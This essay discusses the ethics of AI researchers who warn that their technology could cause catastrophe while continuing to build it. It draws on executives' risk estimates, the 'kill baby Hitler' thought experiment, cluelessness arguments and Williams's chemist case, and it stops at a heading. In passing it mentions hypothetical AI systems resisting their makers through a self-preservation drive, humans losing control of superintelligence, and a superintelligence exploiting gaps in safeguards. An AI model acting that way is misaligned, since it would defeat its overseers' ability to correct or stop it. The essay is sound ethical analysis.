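# Building a technology one believes could cause catastrophe: the ethics of AI researchers who warn of disaster, and the "kill baby Hitler" analogy

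## People who build AI and warn that it may kill

Some of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say publicly that the technology could kill very large numbers of people, or everyone, yet they continue to build it. Whether they may do so, and what would justify or excuse them, are questions in applied ethics. Similar questions arise in older cases: the puzzle about a time traveller who could kill Hitler as a baby, Bernard Williams's story of a chemist who must decide whether to take a post in weapons research, and the choices of the physicists who made the atomic bomb.

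Some people who help build AI believe it has a serious chance of causing mass death. In most trades, someone who believed this about their work would stop. A structural engineer who thought a bridge had a one in ten chance of collapsing under its first traffic would not go on to lay the road surface, and if she did, warning the town would do little to excuse her. The AI builders think their case differs from hers.

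In this report, "catastrophe" means deaths on the scale of a world war or worse, up to human extinction. People who quote the warnings often fail to distinguish a world war's death toll from extinction, though the two are far apart.

### What the builders have said

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declare that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They include the heads of three frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its staff verified the signatures by email or personal contact, and no leader of Meta had signed.

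The sentence is limited evidence of what its signatories believed. It contains no probability, date or demand that anyone stop. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it sincerely, because a risk that large is enough to justify a global priority. The organisers wanted to make the subject easier to raise and to let worried experts see how many others shared their concern. The signatures do show that three chief executives thought the kind of work their companies were doing could lead to extinction, and they carried on with it after signing.

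Amodei has also put numbers on the risk. On 10 July 2023, at a conference in Utah, he guessed that things would go really well but put the risk that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%", as reported by Oreskovic (2023) in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*. By that October the range had widened to a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023). On 17 September 2025 an interviewer in Washington asked him for his "p(doom)", researchers' slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. He said he hated the term, then gave 25% for things going "really, really badly" and 75% for "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). In June 2026 the journalist Emily Chang put the range to him as a 10% to 25% chance of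 "civilizational collapse". He did not dispute it in the broadcast version, Bloomberg Originals' *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*.

Amodei's estimates are for a collapse on the scale of civilisation, not extinction specifically. Such a collapse could leave most people alive or almost nobody, and he has not said how likely each outcome is. He gave no time frame in any of these remarks, though in Utah he added that the gravest risks were "not going to happen tomorrow". Journalists have tended to make his wording stronger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the range as a chance that AI "could destroy humanity", and Windows Central described his 2025 figure of 25% as a chance of "AI dooming us all". Some people inside the labs have estimated the risk of extinction itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put it above 10% within a decade, as reported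 in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Amodei's figure is also for the whole world, not for Anthropic alone. He told Chang that the probability comes from the technology itself, the number of countries and companies, and the new companies that would fill the gap if an existing one left. So the figure doesn't measure the chance that an Anthropic model causes the disaster, or how much safer the world would be if Anthropic closed.

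### The reasons they give

In a September 2026 article published by NDTV and Down To Earth, an associate professor of psychology grouped the builders' reasons into three. Some builders think the benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease, are worth the risk. Some think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, much as engineers cannot fully test a spacecraft on the ground. Others think rivals will build the technology anyway, so it is better for responsible people to build it first. The psychologist thought this last reason was perhaps the most important.

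People also have motives they would not offer as justifications. Elon Musk, whose company xAI released a new model in July 2025, said that month that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the chance of a bad outcome, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". That may well explain why someone builds AI, but it gives people who don't want to die from it no reason to accept the risk.

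### Three questions that people run together

Much of the argument about AI researchers slides between three questions that can have different answers: whether anyone should build this technology, whether a particular person may take part in building it, and whether that person is to blame for taking part.

Whether something should be built, whether a person may work on it, and whether that person deserves blame are separate questions. An inspector who joins a riverside chemical plant to stop its leaks may be acting well, even if the town should never have licensed the plant. A contractor who knows his wiring is poor should turn down a job on a hospital, even though the hospital is worth building. A technician whose employer lied to her about the product may deserve no blame for helping with something she ought to have left alone. Someone who takes a permissible job for the salary, without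 a thought for the danger, may deserve some.

The builders' reasons support different conclusions. An appeal to benefits is an argument that somebody should build the technology. The claim that rivals will build it anyway is an argument only for taking part, and a person can make it while wishing the technology did not exist. The claim about learning by building supports building something, but it does not settle how powerful a system the research needs or who should be trusted with it.

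Amodei's position has elements of more than one. He said in Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that he is "not someone who believes we should shut this technology down", and he expects the good to outweigh the harm. But he has also written that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", in an essay that Axios previewed in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If powerful AI is inevitable, there is little practical point in asking whether anyone should build it, and the important questions are who takes part and how. If it is not, a person who calls it inevitable while helping to build it risks citing his own conduct as part of his excuse for building it.

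### Five concepts

*Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a one in fifty chance of winning £100 has an expected value of £2, so £3 is too much to pay for one. The expected number of deaths can be high even when the probability of disaster is low. A 1% chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives, about the death toll of the Second World War.

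The *counterfactual effect* of an act is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. If a volunteer takes the last place on a soup kitchen's rota while ten people are waiting for it, her counterfactual effect is close to nothing, because one of them would have served the same soup. For a frontier lab, the relevant comparison is between the probability of catastrophe with the lab and the probability without it. Amodei's range is an estimate of the probability with Anthropic. He has published no figure for a world without it, but according to the summary that accompanies the longer Bloomberg Originals interview, he argued that Anthropic's actions lower the probability of collapse more than they raise it. Someone could accept either his 25% estimate or this argument without accepting the other.

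*Complicity* is responsibility for someone else's wrong that comes from contributing to it. If a man lends his van to friends he knows are planning a burglary, he is complicit, and most people would think so even if the friends could have borrowed another van next door. This is awkward for anyone who relies on counterfactual effects alone, because the lender still seems partly responsible for a burglary that would have happened without his van.

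A *moral constraint* is a rule against a kind of act that holds even when breaking it would have better results. For example, a teacher should not punish a pupil she knows is innocent, even if doing so would quiet an unruly class. The most serious constraint forbids killing an innocent person. Philosophers disagree about whether such rules may be broken when enough is at stake, and whether they cover acts that only carry a risk of killing.

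That last case is *risk imposition*, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend gambles with the safety of anyone who might be coming, even if he meets nobody. We accept many smaller impositions, such as the slight danger every driver poses to pedestrians. The usual defences are that the risk is low, that everyone gains from the practice, or that the people exposed agreed to it.

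Comparisons with aircraft recur in this debate and show how much consent matters. When Chang asked whether something that Anthropic built might cause the collapse, Amodei replied that the head of an airline ten times safer than its competitors still could not promise that no plane would ever crash. Chang answered that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. Amodei was comparing the airline with its competitors, while Chang was comparing flying with staying on the ground. Axios made a comparison close to Chang's, imagining Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Both comparisons are too favourable to AI developers in one respect, because passengers can choose not to fly. Nobody can opt out of exposure to a catastrophe caused by AI, and most of those exposed have never heard of the people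 creating the risk.

### What is right given the facts, and given a person's beliefs

A nurse injects a patient with a drug from a vial that the pharmacist labelled as an antibiotic, but the vial contains poison. She should not have injected it given the facts, although she did exactly what she should have given what she believed. In the reverse case, a nephew stirs sugar into his aunt's tea, believing it is arsenic. He has done something dreadful even though she is unharmed.

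Acting well under uncertainty can mean giving up the best outcome to avoid the worst, which suggests that the standard of belief is more than a guess at what the facts require. The philosopher Frank Jackson describes a doctor who has three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which. She should prescribe A, although she knows it is not the best drug given the facts.

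An AI researcher is in something like the doctor's position. Nobody can know in advance how advanced AI will turn out, so a person has to act on what seems likely. This appears to favour caution, and perhaps it does, but a builder has a serious reply, which is that there may be no safe option like drug A. If others will build the technology whatever he does, staying out is also risky, and it leaves the outcome in their hands. The strength of that reply depends on facts about rivals and governments, and the builder is uncertain about those too.

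People can form beliefs carelessly, so most philosophers who judge people by their beliefs would add that the beliefs must be based on evidence. A researcher's duty does not become lighter if he talks himself down from a 10% to a 1% risk of catastrophe in the week he can first sell his shares, or heavier if a single film frightens him.

### Doubts about the warnings

The most common doubt is about motive. Axios reported that when Hubinger's estimate reached a wide public in September 2026, many people took it for either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Warning that a product might end the world can make it sound powerful. Axios's technology editor Scott Rosenberg had earlier observed that enthusiasts and doomsayers both hold a self-serving view that puts their own work at the centre of the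 universe. A related charge is that frightened governments write rules that only rich incumbents can meet. The chipmaker Nvidia accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture", according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic answered that he had called for a transparency standard that would also bind Anthropic.

When Chang raised the charge of "doom marketing" over Amodei's forecasts of lost jobs, he replied that the accusation is "itself cheap marketing". On the separate suggestion that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model for publicity, he said that doing so had hurt the company "enormously commercially". Outsiders should discount that somewhat, since he is describing his own sacrifice. Better evidence against the charge comes from people with nothing to sell. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed the 2023 statement, as did many other university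 scientists. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies by June 2025 over grave concerns about the technology, and people who quit for that reason are unlikely to be trying to promote their employer. Marketing may influence what some executives say and when they say it, but it is a poor explanation of the warnings as a whole, and a warning can be true even if it is profitable.

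The doubt about the numbers is harder to dismiss. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire at one in three hundred by counting past fires, but no one has a record of past civilisations that built superintelligence, meaning an AI system that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Published figures run from well under 1% to above 99%, and they differ in what counts as doom, over what period, and on what conditions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects that people would "permanently lose control" of superintelligence, but only if they build it without better alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend). Axios noted that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Amodei's estimate has moved from 10–20% to 10–25% to a flat 25%, which looks more like a way of speaking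 than the result of a calculation.

All this is a good reason not to rely on the exact figures, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. Not knowing whether a mushroom is poisonous doesn't make it acceptable to eat it, and a builder who says "10%, but really I have no idea" has admitted to a danger he can't rule out. Whether the risk is 1% or 25% could well decide whether building is justified, but building needs a justification in either case.

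Other sceptics reject the danger itself. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed it on the ground that AI is just mathematics, reasoning that Amodei criticised at a conference described by Hays (2024). This argument is weak, since the software that guides a missile is also mathematics. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argues more persuasively that intelligence does not bring with it a drive for self-preservation, and that engineers need not build one into a machine. If he is right, machines need not have the drive that makes them resist their makers in some of the best-known stories, though people could still use such machines to kill.

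Suppose that sceptics of this last kind are right, and that no AI system was ever going to cause a catastrophe. A builder who believed otherwise will have no victims, but he did not know that when he went to work. He believed he was helping to expose everyone alive to a chance of death, which makes him more like the nephew with the sugar than the nurse, even if, unlike the nephew, he hoped that the harm would never come. He cannot defend himself by saying that things may well turn out fine, because a person who puts the risk at 25% has already counted the 75% chance that they do. LeCun does not face this difficulty, because he does not hold the belief. An executive who only pretends to hold it avoids the difficulty too, but is open to the simpler accusation that he lied to the public about a mortal danger. The sincere builder needs either an honest change of mind or a reason for taking part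 that is strong enough to justify the risk he believes in.

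## Killing baby Hitler, and how far the case fits the makers of AI

One way to test a builder's reason for taking part is to compare it with a case in which people already know how far they would go to prevent a catastrophe. The best-known case is whether you would kill Adolf Hitler as a baby if you could travel back in time. Someone who says yes is willing to kill an innocent person to prevent a disaster, so it would be strange for them to take a salary for work that they say brings another disaster closer.

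### From a pulp magazine to a reader poll

The idea of going back in time to kill Hitler as a child predates his defeat. In *I Killed Hitler* (Farley, 1941), a story in the American magazine *Weird Tales*, a painter from Massachusetts travels to 1899 to murder his distant cousin, the future dictator, who is then ten years old. A mystic has warned him that killing the boy would only produce another dictator, but the painter wants glory and resents the military draft for interrupting his career. He wins the boy over with coins and sketches, lures him into the woods with the promise of a painting lesson and wrings his neck. When he returns to the present, three men salute him as Führer and he orders an attack on America.

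*I Killed Hitler* is the earliest story about killing Hitler known to the compiler of ITTDB, an online database of time-travel fiction. A month later *Astounding* published Jack Williamson's *Backlash*, about attacking an enemy in "his vulnerable past". ITTDB counts it in the same genre, although the story does not name Hitler.

The question reached a much larger public on 23 October 2015, when the *New York Times Magazine* released the results of a reader survey. Some 42% said they would kill the baby, 30% said they would not and 28% were unsure, according to JTA's *NY Times Magazine asks readers* (2015). The magazine had surveyed 3,000 subscribers, and its editor, Jake Silverstein, told CNNMoney (2015) that he had expected more of them to say yes. Subscribers to one magazine are hardly a sample of humanity, but the split is a warning against treating either answer as obvious. Jeb Bush,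 who was then seeking the Republican nomination for president, had no such doubts. "Hell yeah, I would," he said, as quoted by Beard (2015), in *Would you kill baby Hitler?*

James Gleick, who has written a history of time travel, says in Open Culture's *Would You Go Back to 1889 and Take Out Baby Hitler?* (2019) that the question poses a scientific problem as well as an ethical one. The scientific problem may make the killing impossible. If there is only one past, Hitler survived infancy and killed himself in Berlin in 1945, so a traveller cannot have killed him in his cradle in 1889. *Time travel and it's desires* (Matthews, 2015), originally an article for Vox, quotes the philosopher David Lewis on the same point. Lewis imagined a man called Tim who goes back to 1921 to kill his grandfather, and argued that Tim must fail because there is only one 1921 and the grandfather survived it. On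 this view, travel to the past may still be possible, but whatever the traveller does there was always part of what happened. His gun might jam, or he might shoot the wrong child. In an episode of *The Twilight Zone* that Matthews describes, the assassin kills the baby, but the mother adopts another and raises him as Adolf, and the Holocaust follows as before.

Matthews removes the time machine from the case, which avoids the paradox and leaves the ethical question the same. His agent is an Austrian man living in Braunau am Inn, Hitler's birthplace, in 1889. The man has a premonition of what the baby will do if he lives, and knows it is correct.

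### The main answers

People who would kill the baby usually argue from the number of lives saved. Matthews thinks the question is easy if the killing prevents the war and the Holocaust and nothing worse takes their place. One death would then save more than forty million lives, and a person need not be a strict utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total happiness they produce, to accept it. In Mother Jones' *Of Course You Should Go Back in Time and Kill Hitler* (2015), Kevin Drum conceded that the war might have happened anyway, but thought that even a reasonable chance of stopping it would justify killing a baby who would grow up to be a monster. Drum's version is more relevant to AI, where nobody can offer more than a chance of preventing catastrophe.

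A writer for Washington Monthly called Drum and Bush "obviously and catastrophically wrong". He assumed perfect foresight and no risk of a worse successor, and still opposed the killing because the baby has done nothing wrong. Killing him therefore cannot be a punishment, and it isn't ordinary self-defence either, since he will threaten nobody for decades. Critics also asked where such killings would stop, given that Stalin and Pol Pot were babies too.

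This answer relies on the moral constraint against killing the innocent. If that constraint can ever be overridden, saving forty million lives should be enough to override it. A person who still refuses to kill the baby must either treat the constraint as absolute and let the forty million die, or find another way to save them.

Some commentators think they have found an alternative to killing the boy, which is to raise him differently. The comedian Stephen Colbert said he would bring Hitler up in a loving home. *'The Twilight Zone' Saw the Dangerous Ethics of Killing Baby Hitler* reports that Ben Shapiro, a conservative commentator, told an anti-abortion rally in 2019 that "Baby Hitler was a baby", and that Matthews found his remarks "baffling". The idea has some merit. Frederick Redlich, a psychiatrist who studied Hitler's early years, judged him a fairly normal child, which suggests that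 the things that happened to him did much to shape his later life. If kidnapping him would be enough, murder is unnecessary, and even a strict utilitarian should prefer the kidnapping. But the proposal changes the question, because Drum's assassin has only a few seconds at the cradle and cannot provide a happy childhood in that time.

The remaining reason for refusing is that nobody knows what would happen next. Inverse's *A Philosopher Weighs in on Whether or Not You Should Kill Baby* reports that many people who responded to the Twitter poll argued that removing Hitler would not necessarily have prevented the evils of nationalism in a depressed Germany. BioEdge's *An excursion into time machine ethics* reports that the philosopher Janet Stemwedel doubted the utilitarian answer because the world has too many moving parts. In Stephen Fry's novel *Making History*, a student makes Hitler's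 father infertile, and the Nazis find a more capable leader who acquires nuclear weapons, destroys Moscow and exterminates the Jews of Europe. Fry's plot is only one possibility, but the philosophical worry about unknown consequences is more general and, if sound, applies to everything anyone does.

### Lenman's bandit

The philosopher James Lenman set out this version in his 2000 paper *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*. Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends entirely on its results. Lenman's story, which Matthews quotes at length, takes place in southern Germany around 100 BC. A bandit called Richard has killed everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. She is a remote ancestor of Hitler, so Hitler's victims died, in a sense, because Richard spared her.

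Lenman does not conclude that Richard should have killed Angie. If he had, her son might have avenged her, and Richard's widow might have remarried. 115 generations later, the widow might have had a descendant called Malcolm the Truly Appalling, a conqueror whose crimes were far worse than Hitler's. Nobody can know whether sparing Angie made history better or worse. Lenman thinks the same is true of nearly everything we do, and that a moral theory that makes rightness depend on such facts cannot guide anyone.

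The story is contrived, but Greaves's *Cluelessness* shows that its mechanism is ordinary. A man stops to help an old lady across the road. Both then reach every later point on their journeys at slightly different times, and they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and that difference is enough for a different sperm to reach the egg. A different person is then born, with a lifetime of different actions and different descendants.

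Such effects grow over time because they reach more people with each generation. Nor can we expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. Suppose that each unforeseen effect adds or subtracts one unit of value, with equal probability. The total's typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects, so it is about 8 units after a hundred effects and about 80 after ten thousand. Most of the good and bad effects offset each other, but the remainder eventually becomes much larger than the good of helping one pedestrian. Greaves therefore accepts part of Lenman's case, that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will have better total results than another.

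She replies that we don't need to be. We can judge an act by its expected value, given what the agent had reason to believe, as Jackson's doctor did when she chose a drug she knew was not the best. Richard has no more reason to think that a tyrant will descend from Angie than that one will arise because he kills her, so these possibilities cancel out when he compares the expected value of the two acts. He can foresee that Angie and her unborn child will live if he spares her, so he was right to do so.

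Lenman anticipated this reply and objected that it depends on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give equal probability to possibilities when we have no evidence favouring any of them. In its general form, the principle leads to contradictions. In Greaves's example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance that the book is red is a half, but if they are red, blue, green and yellow, it is a quarter.

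This problem is real, but it gives Richard no reason to think mercy more likely than murder to produce a tyrant. Greaves argues that the principle of indifference is reasonable in cases like his, despite the trouble it causes elsewhere. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) defends the principle more modestly, arguing that we cannot prove it independently but that practical reasoning would be impossible without it. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that borrows Lenman's title, goes further and puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. It argues that the chance of a rescued child being an ancestor of a future Hitler is no reason against the rescue unless the sceptic can show that leaving the child to die makes a future Hitler less likely.

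This does not resolve a harder problem, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness. It arises when we have definite reasons to expect large effects in both directions but no good way to weigh them. A commenter on the forum post gives the example of saving a child, which also affects economic growth, the climate and the number of farmed animals. Some of these effects may be good and others bad. Unlike Richard's uncertainties, these are not symmetrical, so we cannot disregard them.

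Killing Hitler in 1889 falls between the two. We have good evidence that he mattered a great deal to what the Nazis did, but also reasons to think that defeat, depression and antisemitism might have brought another such regime to power, or that without the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union might have fought a worse one. Matthews finds the problem "all but unsolvable", which seems too pessimistic. The war and the Holocaust were among the worst events in history, so an unknown alternative is more likely to be milder than worse. But the history we know also includes eighty years without a nuclear war, partly through luck, and the assassin would be putting that at risk. The expected value probably still favours a world without Hitler, though by a smaller and much less certain margin than forty million lives.

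Nobody knows what will come of AI builders' work, but this cluelessness does not excuse those who hold the beliefs that Amodei has expressed. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if the agent's choice changes its probability in some definite way, even if the effect remains unlikely. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, makes a related point with a psychopath who is considering wiring a doomsday device to a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, billions of people die. Hájek denies that there is any fact about how the coin would land, so we can say only that billions might die, not that they would. An ethical theory has to count that chance, because a theory based solely on what would happen has trouble explaining why the psychopath must not wire the device.

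A researcher who works on safety has a better claim to be clueless. Her methods may make a model less dangerous, but they may also make it easier to sell, which brings in money for a more powerful one. She has definite reasons for and against her work, and may have no reliable way to compare them.

### Comparing the assassin with the researcher

The nearest published comparison with AI does not involve Hitler. *Would you kill a superintelligent baby?*, a forum post, imagines a human infant with an IQ in the thousands who might grow up to dominate humanity. The baby stands for an early AI system, and killing it stands for shutting down a project before the system becomes too capable to control. The post is about what we owe the system and does not discuss whether anyone may work on it. Readers disliked the post, and one declined to answer but usefully observed that most of us judge killing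 an existing being very differently from preventing it from existing. A researcher who turns down a job at a frontier lab is like a couple who decide not to have a child, in that neither has killed anyone.

The most important difference between the two cases is that the assassin has to kill someone to prevent the harm, while the researcher need only decline to contribute. Most people think it is worse to kill than to let die. This belief counts against the assassination, because an assassin who walks away only fails to prevent crimes that Hitler will commit. It also counts against the researcher's work, because she harms nobody by leaving and may help cause the disaster by staying. The innocent people in her case are those the technology may kill, so a rule that protects the innocent protects them from her work. Even if the rule does not cover a mere risk of killing, it does not give her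 permission to impose one.

The assassin knows from history what Hitler did, while the researcher has only a forecast. Even so, a 0.5% chance of killing everyone has the same expected death toll as the certain death of forty million people. But that is the risk from the whole industry, and one researcher contributes only a small part of it. If her work raises the chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected death toll is 8,000, which would be more than enough to make most jobs morally unacceptable. She may have no idea, though, whether the true figure is one in a million or one in a billion, or whether her work reduces the risk.

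The cases also differ in what is lost by preventing the catastrophe. If the assassin kills the baby, the foreseeable harms are the baby's death and his parents' grief. If researchers stop building AI, they may give up cures for diseases that will otherwise kill people now living. The Hitler case cannot help us weigh such benefits against extinction, because nobody expected comparable benefits from letting him live.

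In both cases, someone else might cause the harm anyway. This is a strong argument against killing baby Hitler, because if another dictator would have taken his place, the assassin has murdered a child for nothing. It is a weaker argument against refusing to build AI, because a researcher whose job goes to another engineer has lost only a salary, even if her refusal changes little.

The assassin is also an outsider who had no part in making Hitler, whereas the researcher is helping to make the technology she fears. Her nearest counterpart in the history of the Nazis is someone like a Munich printer in 1923, whom the party asks to produce its newspaper. Suppose he thinks there is one chance in ten that the party will take power and start a war. He should turn down the work, even if another printer would gladly take it. Refusing doesn't require him to kill anyone or to know for certain what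 the party will do.

Researchers who joined a lab to make AI safer will say the printer is the wrong comparison. They expect the disaster to come from whoever builds the technology most carelessly, and they think staying away would be the real failure to act. By their own account, they are more like a man who joins the Nazi Party in 1920 to moderate it. This is a serious position, and such a man might have done some good. But he would have had to ask how much his talents were strengthening the party, and whether it would listen to him once it no longer needed him.

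### If you would kill the baby, must you refuse to build?

The argument for saying so is simple and appealing. If preventing a catastrophe can justify killing an innocent child, which is about the worst thing a person can do, it can surely require an AI researcher to do something far less drastic and find another job.

The argument applies only to a researcher who believes that her leaving would make the catastrophe less likely. If she believes that and would kill the baby, it is very hard to see how she could justify staying. Her position is even weaker if she would kill on Drum's "reasonable chance" and not only if certain, because she then accepts that a moderate probability of preventing mass death can justify an extreme act.

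The baby Hitler argument does not work against a researcher who believes that her presence makes no difference or reduces the danger. She can consistently support killing the baby and keep her job, because she judges both acts by their results and thinks the results favour both. The argument is therefore least effective against the people it seems to be aimed at. People who would kill the baby tend to care most about the difference an act makes, and a researcher who thinks she is replaceable defends her job on the same grounds.

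A different argument applies to people who would spare the baby. If they spare him because killing the innocent is wrong even to save millions, they can hardly accept exposing billions of innocent people to a risk of death for the sake of a product. They may also think a researcher is complicit even if someone else would have done the same work. So whichever answer a researcher gives about Hitler, she needs a further reason to justify building the technology. She needs evidence about the effects of her own participation, which the thought experiment cannot provide.

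### Does "raise him well" support building AI carefully?

Some people would give the young Hitler a better childhood, and an AI company that takes alignment seriously can compare itself to them. It can say that it too rejects both murder and neglect, and that it intends to raise something potentially dangerous so that it turns out well.

Unlike a future AI system, the baby in the comparison already exists. He needs care and has a right to it, whatever he may become. If no one builds the AI system, no one has abandoned it or failed in a duty to it. The developer's proposal is closer to conceiving a child who has a substantial chance of becoming a mass murderer, and relying on a plan to be an excellent parent.

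Billions of people have raised children, usually with tolerable results, but no one has ever raised a superintelligence. A child who goes wrong is also only one human being among many who can restrain him. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion article in Scientific American, claims that safeguards can never be more than probabilistic and that a superintelligent system will exploit any gap in them. On this view, attempts to make AI safer merely encourage people to build it. This goes too far, because all safeguards are probabilistic, including the brakes on a bus, and the article assumes that AI would become superintelligent almost overnight. If progress is slower, developers may have time to notice failures and correct them. But the article is right that good intentions are no substitute for safeguards that work, and a guardian who thinks his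 own methods have a 10% to 25% chance of ending in disaster has not made a strong case for adopting the child.

The comparison works better if the baby will be born regardless. Suppose someone will certainly raise the boy, and the other candidates are his violent father and a political sect. A decent person then has good reason to come forward, even with no guarantee of success. Many careful developers see themselves this way. But the argument now depends on the claim that the technology is inevitable, which has nothing to do with upbringing, and it justifies only developers who act as a responsible guardian would. We would worry about developers whose income depends on rapid progress and who release systems early because a competitor is ahead.

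### Why none of this licenses violence

If it could be right to kill a baby to prevent a catastrophe, someone may ask why it would be wrong to kill engineers whose work will cause one. The case for killing is at its strongest in the film *Terminator 2* (1991). Miles Dyson is a computer engineer whose work will lead to Skynet, a military AI that starts a nuclear war and kills three billion people. Sarah Connor learns this from a machine sent from the future. She goes to Dyson's house, shoots him in the shoulder and stands over him with a gun in front of his family, but she can't bring herself to kill him. Once Dyson learns what his work will cause, he agrees to destroy it, and he dies helping to do so.

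Connor has proof that no one outside fiction could have, but killing Dyson would still have been a mistake, because he was willing to listen. In the real world, experts disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all, and nobody can say which lab or line of research would cause it. An assassin would be killing a researcher for a disaster that may never come, and in which the researcher may have no part.

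He would also accomplish nothing, because thousands of people can do the work and a company would replace a dead engineer within weeks. In the 2003 sequel, the war happens anyway because the military has continued the work without Dyson. Attacks would make labs more secretive, win them public sympathy, and give governments good reason to treat critics of AI as a threat.

Even if a researcher who knowingly endangers others has less claim to protection than a baby, killing him would not be self-defence. We allow people to kill in self-defence only when an attack is imminent and nothing less will stop it. Writing code at a desk is not an imminent attack, and killing the researcher would not remove the danger. The officers who tried to blow up the adult Hitler in July 1944 had a far better case, because he was already murdering millions of people and no court or election could remove him. Opponents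 of AI can still publish, sue, strike, protest and vote, and insiders can resign or tell regulators what they know. As long as those means are open, the ordinary rule against killing applies in full.

The rule also protects us from people who are sincere and wrong. In 2008, some people were convinced that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. If strongly believing that someone's work will kill everyone were enough to justify shooting him, those people would have been entitled to shoot the collider's physicists.

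Prominent campaigners against AI reject such violence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is perhaps the best-known advocate of a complete halt, has said that he opposes violence by individuals and that it would not work, since only an international ban could stop the technology. PauseAI, which organises protests for a halt to frontier development, commits itself to non-violence. Yudkowsky does accept some use of force by governments, and wrote in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that they should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by air strike. That proposal is alarming, and people can reasonably reject it, but he was describing the enforcement of a public agreement between states. Unlike an assassin's victim, the operators of the data centre would know the rule in advance and could avoid the attack by obeying it.

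## George the chemist and the argument that someone else will do it

A researcher can favour killing baby Hitler and still keep working on AI if she thinks another engineer would do her job if she left. People used this defence long before anyone worried about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has called it "the normal excuse", and Anthropic's founders have applied a version of it to their whole company. Philosophers often discuss it using Bernard Williams's story of George, an unemployed chemist, from his half of Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism for and against*.

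### George and Jim

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His poor health rules out some jobs. His wife works to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue regardless. If George refuses, the post will go to a man his age who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along faster. The older chemist made the offer partly because that man's zeal alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

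A simple utilitarian compares the future in which George takes the job with the one in which he refuses it. In both, the laboratory exists and someone fills the post. If George accepts, the research goes more slowly than it would if he refused, his family is less poor, and his children have a better life. The main drawback is his own distress, which seems small by comparison. The utilitarian therefore thinks it is obvious that he should accept.

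Williams paired George with Jim, a botanist who wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. A utilitarian says that Jim should shoot and, as with George, thinks the answer is obvious. Williams thought the utilitarian was wrong about George and probably right about Jim, though he didn't think the answer about Jim was obvious.

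### Negative responsibility and integrity

A consequentialist cares about what happens and gives no further weight to who causes it. Williams argued that this commits consequentialists to *negative responsibility*, the doctrine that people are just as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they do. On this view, if George knows the research will go faster without him, he is responsible for the faster research, even though another man carries it out.

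Many critics of this doctrine reply that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Williams thought that distinction important but too unclear to settle hard cases, so he asked whose plans produce the harm. If Jim refuses, Pedro shoots because he and the captain intend to kill the villagers, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative". Likewise, the keen chemist would work on weapons because he chose to, not because George made him.

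Williams used *integrity* to mean something closer to wholeness than to honesty, its ordinary sense. He meant the connection between what a person does and the commitments around which he has built his life, which might be to a cause, a career or another person. George's opposition to chemical weapons may be such a commitment. A utilitarian will count it, but only as one source of satisfaction among everybody's, and George must set it aside if the total goes against it. That total depends partly on his rival's enthusiasm, so the keener the rival is to make weapons, the stronger George's supposed duty to make them himself. Williams thought it absurd to demand that a man step aside from what his life is about because someone else's plans have changed the total.

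Williams's appeal to integrity explains well why George may refuse the job, but it does much less to show that anyone must refuse. The keen rival acts with perfect integrity when he takes the post, since he believes in the work. Plenty of AI researchers have wanted to build thinking machines since they were students, and asking them to give that up for the general good is the kind of demand Williams objected to. To show that they should leave anyway, a critic has to consider what the work may do to other people.

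### The utilitarian replies

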